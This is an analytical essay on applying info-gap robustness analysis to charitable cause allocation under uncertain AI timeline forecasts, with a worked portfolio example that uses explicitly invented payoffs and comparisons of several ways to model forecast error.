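# How Far AI Timeline Forecasts Can Be Wrong Before a Cause Allocation Fails: Info-Gap Robustness Analysis

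## How an AI timeline forecast affects the choice between causes

People who want to do as much good as they can with a limited budget have to divide it between causes such as global health, animal welfare, nuclear risk and artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Many now rely on an AI timeline forecast, an estimate of when AI will become capable enough to change civilisation drastically (transformative AI). Nobody can check such a forecast in advance, and a division that looks sensible if transformative AI is eight years away may look foolish if it is forty years away. Info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is a method for making decisions with highly uncertain estimates. The analyst starts from a best estimate and works out a plan's robustness, meaning how wrong the estimate can be before the plan misses a target the decision-maker has chosen.

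The public usually sees a forecast as a single year, which leaves out most of the information in it. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that everyone should hold a broad arrival distribution, a spread of probabilities over the dates when advanced AI might arrive, because experts disagree too much for a narrow one to be reasonable and many of them have wide distributions themselves. Most of the experts' distributions rise quickly to a peak and then trail off over decades, so a single year summarises them badly. Ord notes that in one well-known forecaster's distribution, the chance of arrival by the peak year is only 27%.

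The threshold matters too. Ord counts AI as transformative roughly when it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals that people did not intend), or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. He picks that point because plans that mature after it are likely to suffer serious disruption. Other forecasters pick other points. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task came 69 years before the median date for full automation of labour. (Language models did most of the drafting of that review, for the research institute RAND, and human researchers checked it.)

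AI timelines affect the case for work on malaria or factory farming mostly because a lot of charitable work pays off slowly. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI (TAI) within five years at about one in five, so a book project keeps about 80% of its value. Slower work loses more. The charity evaluator GiveWell credits deworming mainly with raising children's earnings once they grow up, which makes its estimate sensitive to the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. GiveWell's rate was 4%, of which 1.4 points covered the chance that some upheaval would stop the benefits from appearing. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that 1.4 points is too low, since AI alone could well cause such an upheaval. A rate of 5% would cut the cost-effectiveness of the deworming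 charities by 19%, and a rate of 7% would cut it by about 45%.

Short timelines can also be a reason to give more to a cause now. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, argues for spending a fixed pot of health money sooner because transformative AI could make the world much richer and so reduce the need for global health giving later. It has raised its near-term commitment for grants through GiveWell to $1 billion (GiveWell, 2026), though AI was only one of several reasons for spending faster. Long timelines make slow work more worthwhile. *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (Dickens, 2026) lists foundational research, moral philosophy and traditional animal advocacy among the things people could then prioritise.

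### Do short timelines make other causes useless?

Some people go much further than raising a discount rate and think the approach of transformative AI makes work on other causes useless, or nearly so. Their reasons rest on quite different expectations about how AI will turn out.

Optimists expect a superintelligent AI that is aligned, meaning that it does what people want. They think it would wipe out malaria and make factory farming obsolete, so spending money on either problem today looks wasteful. But insecticide-treated bed nets last about three years, so a donation for nets loses little value unless AI ends malaria within roughly that time. The optimists also need to explain how intelligence would solve problems that persist for other reasons. Extraordinary treatments for HIV already exist, yet political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure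 that deliver them, which is estimated to cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

Optimists about AI can plausibly argue that a cultivated meat industry might take only a couple of years to build, because AI could design quicker processes and investors could pay for many plants at once. Defenders of animal work do better to concede this and argue from law and custom, since shoppers have been slow to accept substitutes and meat companies will have AI too. No comparable industry would resist ending malaria, which makes it a likelier candidate for an AI solution. Aligned AI could even make things worse for animals if it serves the preferences people show at the supermarket and makes factory farms cheaper to run. Another problem for the optimists is that if a coming superintelligence makes malaria research pointless, it does the same to a good deal of present AI safety research.

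Pessimists expect misaligned AI to kill everyone, which would make work on other causes moot. Nuclear war would also make most present work moot, but few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it, so the difference must lie in the probabilities. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons, figures he has since revised slightly. That hundredfold gap is a good reason to fund AI work, but a poor reason to abandon other causes, because they keep about nine-tenths of their value when the risk is 1 in 10. Someone who puts the chance at 95% should conclude otherwise. Some bad AI outcomes would also leave people and animals alive, for instance under a permanent tyranny or with far more factory farming than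 today, and the threat of these outcomes makes work to reduce their likelihood more valuable.

Some people don't predict whether AI's effects will be good or bad, but expect so much disruption that every present plan will become obsolete. They would rather save money, keep their options open and start again afterward. But experts leave a field that stops paying them, and some knowledge, such as what makes a chicken suffer, will probably still be useful after the transition. Another reply, which seems weaker, is that if nobody can tell whether AI will help or hurt a project, the possibilities cancel out and the present plan remains the best bet. They cancel only if they are about equally large and equally likely, which someone with no idea what AI will do can't assume. A stronger reply is that disruption would also affect AI work, since the laws, the leading companies and the technology itself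 could all change.

The arrival of transformative AI may be a long and uneven transition, but all of these views treat it as a single event that determines the whole value of the future. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something unforeseeable occurred, the century would end in extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and conventional weapons, diplomacy and treaties continued to matter.

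A simpler argument holds even if all the replies succeed. AI work may be worth more than work on other causes even if AI takes nothing away from them. Critics of the replies have pressed this argument hard, and defenders of other causes mostly accept its logic, adding that a full comparison is a much bigger job. They also point to cases where AI raises the value of other work. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons matter more once AI supplies the knowledge that used to be the main obstacle. Such cases are probably a minority, because a project that looked good to people who ignored AI will not usually look better once they take it into account. The critics' argument therefore seems right, so a funder needs to estimate both how much AI's early arrival reduces the value of the other work and how valuable AI work is in the futures where it counts. A moderate estimate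 of that reduction is 50 to 90%.

### Leverage as well as date

That last question is about leverage, which is how much impact a given effort has if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can have the most impact in.

*Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, tries to combine timing and leverage in one distribution. It first replaces the arrival date of transformative AI with the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some before transformative AI and some after. It then multiplies the weight on each period by the leverage available in that period, and calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage".

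The post considers someone deciding whether to start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027, which would make them 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. The post then uses rough weights from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who puts 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. With these weights the degree is better, since the student gives up 15 points and gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18. Finally, the post adjusts for leverage by assuming that effort counts three times as much before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036, because in short timelines fewer people are working on the problem and it is easier to see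 which companies and governments matter. The weights become roughly 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the student would give up 44 points to gain about 17 and should skip the degree.

The multipliers alone reversed the decision, since no AI forecast changed between those last two steps. The author admits that the multipliers may be quite wrong, because they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

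Their direction is also open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of reducing AI takeover risk is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. The note's estimate of that future's value is 30 to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, largely because a very fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. At 50%, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case for the short timeline to offer more leverage. Researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully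 in a year or two. Work on making the future better, given that no takeover happens, has the most leverage on timelines of ten years or more.

None of these works on how a forecast should affect spending measures how wrong the forecast can be before a ranking of causes changes. Searches of the web and of preprints in October 2026 turned up no published info-gap analysis of cause rankings. *How to think about an uncertain future* (weeatquince, 2020) lists info-gap among the planning tools that people concerned with the far future could borrow from other fields, but does no calculation with it. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* comes closer to one. It finds the best spending schedule under one mixture of two rival models of AI arrival, then calculates how much that schedule loses if a different mixture is right. But it concerns the timing of spending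 within AI work, and it relies on probabilities for the rival models, whereas info-gap analysis puts no probabilities on the size of the error.

### A worked example

The following small example uses invented payoffs to show the method, because there is no published case to use. The payoffs are not evidence of what AI work or any other cause is worth, and the calculations based on them do not come from a published source.

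A funder can spend on AI work or on long-horizon work, meaning work outside AI whose benefits build up over decades and shrink if transformative AI comes soon. Arrival is early if it happens within ten years. Every other outcome counts as late, including the one where transformative AI never arrives. Each unit of budget yields this much good:

| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| AI work | 10 | 2 |
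| Long-horizon work | 2 | 6 |

If AI arrives early, long-horizon work loses two-thirds of its value, which is within the 50 to 90% range. It keeps the rest because some benefits come before the arrival. The values for AI work, 10 if arrival is early and 2 if it is late, assume that the work has more leverage when arrival is early. Averaging the multipliers in *Timelines to what?* over the years to 2036, weighted by decision importance, makes AI work about 4.5 times as valuable before the end of 2036 as after it, so a ratio of five is at least close. Forethought would agree that early arrival raises the leverage of work against takeover, which it rates highest on timelines of two to ten years, but would say the opposite about work on improving the future after that.

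Let *p* be the probability of early arrival. The expected value of a unit of work is each payoff multiplied by its probability, added up:

- AI work: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*
- Long-horizon work: 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 4*p*

The funder is choosing between two portfolios. The AI-heavy portfolio puts 75% of the budget into AI work and 25% into long-horizon work. The diversified portfolio puts half into each. Per unit of budget they are worth:

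- AI-heavy: 0.75(2 + 8*p*) + 0.25(6 − 4*p*) = 3 + 5*p*
- Diversified: 0.5(2 + 8*p*) + 0.5(6 − 4*p*) = 4 + 2*p*

The nominal forecast, the best estimate from which the analysis starts, is *p* = 0.6. At that probability, the AI-heavy portfolio scores 6.0 and the diversified one 5.2. They tie when 3 + 5*p* = 4 + 2*p*, so the break-even probability is one third. The AI-heavy portfolio is ahead by 2 (8 against 6) if arrival is early and behind by 1 (3 against 4) if it is late. Because the gain is twice the loss, the portfolios tie when early arrival is half as likely as late arrival.

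*p* is a plain probability, and only the payoffs account for leverage. A funder who replaced *p* with a DIAL weight but kept the payoffs of 10 and 2 would count leverage twice. Expected value alone would favour putting more than 75% of the budget into AI work, since AI work by itself scores 6.8 at the nominal forecast. This is because the example assumes constant returns, so the last unit of budget does as much good as the first. Two reasons to spread money across causes are that returns in real fields diminish as funding grows and that the 0.6 forecast is in doubt.

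These numbers also illustrate the dispute over undercutting and outweighing. If AI does not undercut long-horizon work, that work yields 6 whenever transformative AI arrives. The portfolios become 3 + 6*p* and 4 + 4*p*, and the break-even probability rises to one half. At *p* = 0.6 the AI-heavy portfolio still wins, 6.6 to 6.4, purely because AI work outweighs the alternative, but its lead drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Restoring the undercutting and lowering the early payoff of AI work from 10 to 6 gives the same lead and break-even probability.

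## Info-gap robustness and how it is calculated

Info-gap theory grew out of the engineering work of Yakov Ben-Haim at the Technion in Haifa. The Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* traces it from the assay of materials through mechanical systems and their reliability to decisions of any kind. Reliability engineers traditionally ask how probable it is that a structure will do its job. They can describe flaws in a part's shape, or changes in its load, with probability distributions. But verifying a distribution can be arduous, as the Technion's *Mechanical Reliability* points out, and the analysis that follows can be very difficult. In his 1996 book on reliability, Ben-Haim instead asked how wrong the data and models can be before the design stops meeting its specification.

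That question also applies outside engineering. Ben-Haim turned the method into a general theory of decisions in *Information Gap Decision Theory* (2001; second edition, *Info-Gap Decision Theory*, 2006). Researchers have since applied it to project management, conservation, medicine and finance, among other fields.

An information gap, or info-gap, is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to make a responsible decision. It has two elements, uncertainty and consequence, according to slides from the Technion (2022). A funder who would make the same grants regardless of when transformative AI arrived would have no info-gap about AI timelines, however little they knew about them.

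Ben-Haim recommends info-gap theory only where knowledge is poor, and writes that people who understand a system well can use probability instead (Ben-Haim 2010). In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper to argue that some forecasts will always be poor. What people do depends on what they know, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, so nobody can fully predict what they will do tomorrow. AI timelines look like a clear case, because the arrival date depends on discoveries that researchers have yet to make and on how companies and governments respond to them.

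### A beam with an uncertain load

Every info-gap analysis has a system model, a performance requirement and an uncertainty model. Ben-Haim introduces them in his *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) using the example of a beam supported at each end and loaded along its length.

The system model is an equation that gives the result of a decision for any value of the uncertain quantity. For the beam, it turns the load at every point into a bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam. The performance requirement defines an acceptable result. The beam fails if the bending moment at any point exceeds a critical value, *M*.

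The uncertainty model starts from the engineer's best estimate of the load, which Ben-Haim calls the nominal load. Suppose it is 1,000 newtons per metre along the whole beam. The real load may be heavier in some places and lighter in others, and the engineer doesn't know by how much. For each distance *h*, the model has a set containing every load pattern that stays within *h* of the estimate at every point. If *h* is 200, the set contains every pattern that stays between 800 and 1,200 newtons per metre, including very uneven ones. Since the engineer doesn't know the right value of *h*, the model includes the sets for all values of *h* from zero upward.

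The family of sets has two properties:

- Nesting: a larger *h* gives a set that contains all the smaller ones. Everything possible with an error of 200 is also possible with an error of 300.
- Contraction: when *h* is zero, the set contains only the nominal estimate.

In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (2001), Ben-Haim treats nesting as the theory's basic axiom and contraction as a property that most info-gap models share. The engineer thus doesn't know which pattern in the set for a given *h* is the real one, or how large *h* should be.

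The sets contain no probabilities. Saying that a value lies between 800 and 1,200 is a much weaker claim than saying that every value in that range is equally likely. An info-gap model is compatible with infinitely many probability distributions and favors none of them. Equal likelihood is also a less neutral assumption than it looks, because it depends on how a quantity is expressed. If every value of a probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the values of the corresponding odds are not, although odds and probabilities carry the same information.

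To find the beam's robustness, the engineer looks for the worst load in each set. This sounds hard, since each set contains infinitely many patterns, but all downward load bends the beam the same way. The worst pattern is therefore the heaviest one, with the load at the nominal value plus *h* everywhere. A uniform load *w* on a beam of length *L* produces its largest bending moment in the middle, where it equals *wL*²/8. Writing *w₀* for the nominal load, the largest bending moment that can occur within *h* of the estimate is

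(*w₀* + *h*)*L*²/8

The beam is safe as long as this is no more than *M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *h* gives the robustness:

ĥ = 8*M*/*L*² − *w₀*

The first term is the heaviest uniform load the beam can carry, and the second is the load the engineer expects, so robustness is the difference between them. For example, a beam 4 metres long with a critical bending moment of 5,000 newton-metres (invented figures, like the nominal load) can carry 2,500 newtons per metre, so its robustness is 1,500. The load could be two and a half times the estimate without breaking the beam. If the beam were 5 metres long, it could carry only 1,600, and its robustness would be 600.

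Robustness also depends on the shape of the sets. Suppose the engineer knew that the load was greatest in the middle and tapered smoothly to nothing at the supports, and that any error followed the same curve. Ben-Haim shows that the 8 in the formula then becomes π², or about 9.87, which would raise the robustness of the same 4-metre beam to about 2,080, measured at the middle. The increase comes from knowing more about where the load can be, which rules out some of the worst patterns. Two robustness figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of sets.

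### The robustness function

The general formula does for any decision what the last few steps did for the beam. Let *q* be the decision, *u* the uncertain quantity, *R*(*q*, *u*) the result, *r* the performance target and *U*(*h*) the set of values of *u* within *h* of the best estimate. The robustness of the decision is

ĥ(*q*, *r*) = max { *h* : [ min *R*(*q*, *u*) over all *u* in *U*(*h*) ] ≥ *r* }

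It is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. *R*(*q*, *u*) is the result of the decision if the uncertain quantity turns out to be *u*.
2. "min … over all *u* in *U*(*h*)" is the worst result the decision can give if the estimate is wrong by no more than *h*.
3. "≥ *r*" checks whether that worst result still meets the target. If it does, every other case in the set meets it too.
4. "max { *h* : … }" picks the largest *h* that passes the check.

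If no value of *h* meets the target, the robustness is defined as zero. When smaller results are better, as with the bending moment, the calculation uses the maximum instead of the minimum, and the target is an upper limit. Finding the worst result in each set resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Critics and defenders of info-gap theory disagree about how much the two methods differ.

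The same procedure works for the funder in the worked example. The decision is the AI-heavy portfolio, the uncertain quantity is *p*, with a best estimate of 0.6, and the system model is the expected value 3 + 5*p*. Ben-Haim allows the uncertain quantity to be a whole probability distribution, and his 2001 paper lists putting an imperfectly known distribution inside an info-gap model as one way to combine info-gap and probabilistic methods. The funder still uses *p* to calculate an expected value but attaches no probabilities to the possible errors in *p*.

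Suppose the funder needs an expected value of at least 4.5 per unit of budget. The set *U*(*h*) contains every *p* between 0.6 − *h* and 0.6 + *h*, leaving out anything below 0 or above 1. The portfolio does worse as *p* falls, so the worst case in the set is *p* = 0.6 − *h*, where the portfolio is worth

3 + 5(0.6 − *h*) = 6 − 5*h*

This is at least 4.5 as long as *h* is no more than 0.30, so the robustness of the AI-heavy portfolio at this target is 0.30. The portfolio meets the target only if *p* is at least 0.30, so the forecast of 0.6 can be too high by up to 0.30. Ben-Haim regards "how robust is robust enough?" as a value judgment, so the calculation can inform a decision about whether 0.30 is enough but can't settle it.

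A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the sets in this example stop growing once *h* reaches 0.6, when they contain every possible value of *p*. Even at the worst of these values, the AI-heavy portfolio is worth 3. A funder who needed only 3 could therefore never miss the target because of a forecast error, and the portfolio's robustness would have no upper limit. The beam has no guaranteed minimum performance, because the load on it can always be heavier.

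Forecast errors can also be favorable. Ben-Haim defines a decision's opportuneness as the smallest *h* at which some case in the set would produce a windfall, a result far better than the decision-maker needs. If the funder would count 7 as a windfall, the AI-heavy portfolio could reach it at *p* = 0.8, so its opportuneness is 0.20. A lower figure is better because a smaller error is enough to produce a windfall. Ben-Haim expects most people to care mainly about robustness and suggests using opportuneness to choose between options that are about equally robust.

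### The trade-off and zeroing properties

Two general properties of robustness follow almost directly from nesting and contraction.

Stricter targets have lower robustness. As *h* grows, the sets take in more cases without losing any, so the worst result can only get worse or stay the same. A stricter target never allows a value of *h* that a looser one ruled out, so the largest allowed value can't go up. If the engineer wanted the bending moment in the 4-metre beam to stay below 4,000 newton-metres instead of 5,000, the robustness would fall from 1,500 to 1,000. Each 0.5 increase in the funder's target lowers the AI-heavy portfolio's robustness by 0.10.

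This relationship also gives a quick way to draw a robustness curve, the graph of robustness against the target. The analyst can calculate the worst result at each *h*, plot it and then swap the axes, instead of solving for ĥ at every target.

A decision has zero robustness when its target equals the result that the best estimate predicts, a property that Ben-Haim calls zeroing. By contraction, the set at *h* = 0 contains only the best estimate, so the decision just meets the target if the estimate is exactly right. Once *h* is above zero, the set includes cases on the unfavourable side of the estimate, and those miss the target. The 4-metre beam would have zero robustness if it were built to withstand exactly the 2,000 newton-metres that the expected load produces. The AI-heavy portfolio also has zero robustness at a target of 6.0, its value at the nominal forecast.

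Zeroing requires that even a tiny error can make the result worse. This holds for almost any real decision, but the worked example has an exception. A portfolio with one third of the budget in AI work and two thirds in long-horizon work is worth about 4.67 whether arrival is early or late, so no error in *p* can push its value below the prediction, though errors in the payoffs could.

### Why Ben-Haim would not choose the best prediction

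Ben-Haim thinks it is a mistake under severe uncertainty to choose the option that would do best if the forecast were right, which he calls outcome optimisation. His lecture notes give the example of an investor who chooses the portfolio with the highest predicted return. The slightest unfavourable error would invalidate that prediction, a problem he calls zeroing. According to slides from the Technion (2016), a model usually gets some things right and others badly wrong, and an optimiser exploits both to the extreme.

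Zeroing isn't enough to argue against choosing the option with the best prediction. Nearly every option has zero robustness at its own predicted result, including whichever one Ben-Haim would prefer, so zeroing can't favour one over another. A tiny error also does little harm. The comparison depends on how fast each option gets worse as the error grows. The AI-heavy portfolio loses 0.05 for every 0.01 by which *p* falls short of the forecast, and the diversified portfolio loses 0.02. The option with the best prediction may therefore be less robust at a lower target, in which case the two robustness curves cross. If they don't cross, outcome optimisation and Ben-Haim's rule lead to the same choice.

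Ben-Haim's rule is robust satisficing. "Satisficing", a term from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, means aiming for a result that is good enough. The decision-maker sets a target and then chooses the option with the greatest robustness at that target, which maximises the room for error instead of the result. If the target is as high as the best predicted result of any option, the satisficer chooses the same option as the optimiser, so he describes outcome optimisation as a special case of satisficing.

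The choice therefore depends on what the decision-maker needs. Ben-Haim compares a familiar technology with a promising but less certain one. It makes sense to switch if the familiar technology is clearly inadequate and to keep it if it reliably does everything required, even if the predictions for each technology are the same in both situations. He concludes that info-gap theory "does not determine a unique 'rational decision'" and is better seen as a tool for exploring options.

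The case for robust satisficing depends on the premise that a reliable adequate result is worth more than an unreliable excellent one. This is easy to accept for a beam, which either holds or breaks, but harder to accept for a funder, because an expected value of 4.4 is nearly as good as 4.5. A funder who wants to do as much good as possible has to explain why meeting a particular target matters so much.

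Ben-Haim also offers an argument that doesn't depend on that premise. He claims that the more robust option is often the one more likely to meet the target, even though the analysis uses no probabilities. In his simplest case, the decision-maker knows exactly what the familiar option will deliver. Keeping it is certain to succeed if that is enough to meet the target, and certain to fail if it isn't, in which case switching can't be worse. The decision-maker can therefore find the option with the better chance without knowing how likely the unfamiliar option's outcomes are.

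The claim holds for the two portfolios in the worked example. Both are worth more when *p* is higher, so each needs *p* to be above some minimum to meet a given target. The portfolio with the lower minimum is more robust and succeeds whenever the other does, so it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever probabilities one assigns to the values of *p*.

Greater robustness may not mean a better chance of success when options are vulnerable to opposite errors. Consider a funder with a target of 3.2 who must put everything into one kind of work. AI work, worth 2 + 8*p*, meets the target only if *p* is at least 0.15, so its robustness is 0.45. Long-horizon work, worth 6 − 4*p*, meets it only if *p* is at most 0.70, so its robustness is 0.10. But if the right value of *p* is 0.1, long-horizon work is worth 5.6 and AI work 2.8, so only the less robust option meets the target. Someone who thought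 very low values of *p* were likely would have good reason to ignore the robustness figures. Ben-Haim accepts that the more robust option isn't always the more likely to succeed, and the theorems he relies on hold only under particular conditions.

He also points to evidence that foraging animals and investors behave like robust satisficers, and argues that competition would have eliminated them if this were a poor strategy. Most of that evidence comes from his own work with co-authors. It also concerns settings where falling below a threshold can be fatal, while a foundation that backs the wrong cause will usually still have money to give the next year.

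## Ways to describe an error in a timeline forecast

The AI-heavy portfolio has a robustness of 0.30 at a target of 4.5, but that figure covers only errors in the probability of early arrival. Forecasters can also put the median date in the wrong year, give the arrival distribution the wrong shape, or leave out a possibility. An info-gap analyst needs a different family of nested sets for each kind of error, and the same value of *h* means something different in each family.

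The portfolio misses that target once *p* drops below 0.30, so the analyst can compare the families by how large *h* must be in each before the sets allow a fall from 0.6 to 0.30. The payoffs are still the invented ones, and the calculations with them don't come from a published source.

### An interval around the probability of early arrival

The simplest family is the one that gave the AI-heavy portfolio its robustness of 0.30:

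*U*(*h*) = { *p* : max(0, 0.6 − *h*) ≤ *p* ≤ min(1, 0.6 + *h*) }

An *h* of 0.1 means the right probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Info-gap sets normally grow without limit, but these stop at 0 and 1, a cut-off that requires no knowledge of AI. Ben-Haim (2008) explains in *Info-Gap Economics* that the cut-off is harmless because it comes from the definition of a probability.

The interval can be asymmetrical. A funder who suspects that forecasters tend to expect AI too soon could let *p* fall twice as fast as it rises, from 0.6 − 2*h* to 0.6 + *h*. The robustness would drop to 0.15 because *h* has a different meaning, although the portfolio is no more fragile than before.

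Measuring an error as a fraction of the estimate, as many of Ben-Haim's models do, causes a similar problem. If *p*, the probability of early arrival, falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the error is 50%. The same change raises the probability of late arrival from 0.4 to 0.7, which is an error of 75%. Plain differences in probability avoid this problem because the difference is 0.3 in both cases.

An interval around *p* captures only how much of the arrival distribution falls within ten years. It does not distinguish arrival next year from arrival in nine years, or arrival in eleven years from no arrival at all.

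### A median date that is too early or too late

People usually argue about timelines in years. To turn a median date into a value of *p*, the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution, and the easiest assumption is that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. If the median is *m* years away, the chance of still waiting halves every *m* years, so after ten years

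*p* = 1 − 2^(−10/*m*)

A *p* of 0.6 means that 2^(−10/*m*) is 0.4, which makes *m* about 7.6 years. This corresponds to a chance of about 8.8% each year. The sets are

*U*(*h*) = { *m* : max(0, 7.6 − *h*) ≤ *m* ≤ 7.6 + *h* }

and *h* is a number of years.

Equal errors in years have unequal effects on *p*. At the forecast median, *p* is 0.60. It falls to 0.42 if the median is five years later, 0.33 if ten years later, and 0.26 if fifteen years later, but rises to 0.93 if the median is five years earlier. The AI-heavy portfolio can tolerate a median of up to 19.4 years, so its robustness is about 11.9 years.

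The conversion depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A forecaster with a median of 12 years would have a *p* of 0.44 under a constant yearly chance, but a forecaster with the same median who was confident that AI would arrive in 11 to 13 years would have a *p* close to zero. The constant-chance curve also peaks in the first year, whereas Ord found that most experts' distributions rise to a peak later. When a forecaster has published a probability of arrival within ten years, it's better to use that than to derive one from the median.

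### Probability moved between dates

A forecaster may have the wrong probabilities on many dates at once. A third family allows any such mistake, as long as correcting it would mean moving no more than *h* of the probability from some dates to others. Write *πᵢ* for the forecast's probability of date *i*, and *qᵢ* for an alternative probability. Then

*U*(*h*) = { *q* : ½ Σ |*qᵢ* − *πᵢ*| ≤ *h* }

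The formula halves the sum because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is and once where it should be. Statisticians call the result the total variation distance. An *h* of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability is in the wrong place.

The worst case is easy to find. It takes probability from the window in which the portfolio does best and puts it in the window in which the portfolio does worst, so

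worst value = nominal value − *h* × (best payoff − worst payoff)

until the best window is empty. After that, it takes probability from the next-best window. With only two windows, this is the same as changing *p*, so the AI-heavy portfolio is again worth 6 − 5*h* and its robustness is again 0.30.

The two families give different results when there are more windows. Suppose the late window has two halves. Arrival in 10 to 30 years has a probability of 0.2 and makes the AI-heavy portfolio worth 4. Later or no arrival also has a probability of 0.2 and makes it worth 2. The average late payoff is still 3 and the nominal value is still 6.0. But the worst case moves probability from a payoff of 8 to a payoff of 2, so the value falls by 6*h* and the robustness is only 0.25. At *h* = 0.6, the early window has no probability left and the portfolio is worth 2.4. Moving the remaining 0.2 out of the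 middle window would lower the portfolio's value to 2.0.

A close relative of this family has a more natural interpretation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods for making decisions when a probability distribution is uncertain, connects total variation with a model from the statistician Peter Huber, in which some fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source. For a timeline, *h* would be the chance that the forecaster's model is worthless and the arrival date could follow any distribution. The forecast's probability for every date then shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *h*, so *p* can fall only to 0.6(1 − *h*), and the robustness is 0.5. A funder could give the forecast a 50% chance of being worthless, assume that a worthless forecast always means late arrival, and still expect to meet the target.

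Total variation also ignores how far probability moves. Moving probability from year 9 to year 11 counts the same as moving it from year 9 to year 90. The Wasserstein distance corrects this by multiplying each bit of probability by the number of years it moves. In the worked example, the smallest change by this measure that lowers *p* to a given value delays the arrivals forecast shortly before year ten until just after it. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, delaying the arrivals between year 3.9 and year 10 in this way lowers *p* to 0.30, but the average delay over the whole distribution is only one year. The portfolio therefore looks extremely fragile by this measure, mostly because the example's payoffs change abruptly at ten years. It would look much less fragile if the payoffs changed gradually.

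### A limit on relative entropy

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a different distance in their work on robust control, which looks for policies that perform tolerably even if the economist's model is wrong. They limit the relative entropy of the alternative distribution:

*U*(*h*) = { *q* : Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*πᵢ*) ≤ *h* }

With only early and late arrival, the limit becomes

*p* ln(*p*/0.6) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.4) ≤ *h*

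QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online economics lecture, describes the set of possible distributions as a ball around a baseline distribution, with a larger ball for a decision-maker who trusts the baseline less. In Hansen and Sargent's constraint version, the decision-maker fixes the size of the ball and ranks plans by their worst expected result inside it. An info-gap analyst can use the same balls but leaves the size open and looks for the largest ball in which the plan meets its target under every distribution.

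Relative entropy, measured in nats, is the average strength of the evidence that one observation would give against the forecast if the alternative were right. If the forecast is 0.6 and *p* is really 0.30, the relative entropy is 0.18 nats. If a forecaster said 0.6 about many separate events whose true probability was 0.30, it would take about 16 of them, on average, for the outcomes to favour 0.30 over 0.6 by 20 to 1. Transformative AI will arrive once at most, so nobody can run this check on the timeline forecast itself.

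Small errors use little entropy. A fall in *p* from 0.6 to 0.5 uses 0.02 nats, a fall to 0.4 uses 0.08, and a fall to zero uses 0.92. Because doubling a small error roughly quadruples the entropy, the portfolio's worst value drops steeply at first, in proportion to the square root of *h*. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) show that what makes a plan fragile depends on the family of sets. Under total variation, it is the gap between the plan's best and worst outcomes. Under smooth measures such as relative entropy, it is the standard deviation, which gives little weight to unlikely outcomes. Splitting the late window in two raised the AI-heavy portfolio's gap from 5 to 6, but it raises the standard deviation only from 2.45 to 2.53.

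The worst case within an entropy limit comes from multiplying the probability of each date by *e*^(−*v*/*θ*), where *v* is the portfolio's value if AI arrives on that date, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The constant *θ* is set so that the resulting forecast is exactly at the limit. This shifts probability from dates with good results to dates with bad ones, but a date with zero probability stays at zero. For the AI-heavy portfolio at its robustness limit, *θ* is about 4, and the probability of early arrival falls from 60% to 30%.

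### Fat tails, two peaks and no arrival

The families differ most clearly on mistakes about the shape of the distribution. The table gives the *h* at which each family first includes a particular mistake, starting from a forecast with a constant yearly chance and a *p* of 0.6.

| | Interval around *p* | Median date | Moved probability | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of *h* | Probability | Years | Probability | Nats |
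| *p* is really 0.30 | 0.30 | 11.9 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Fatter tail, *p* still 0.6 | 0 | No *h* | 0.19 | No *h* |
| Two peaks, *p* still 0.6 | 0 | No *h* | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| AI certain never to arrive | 0.6 | No *h* | 1 | No *h* |

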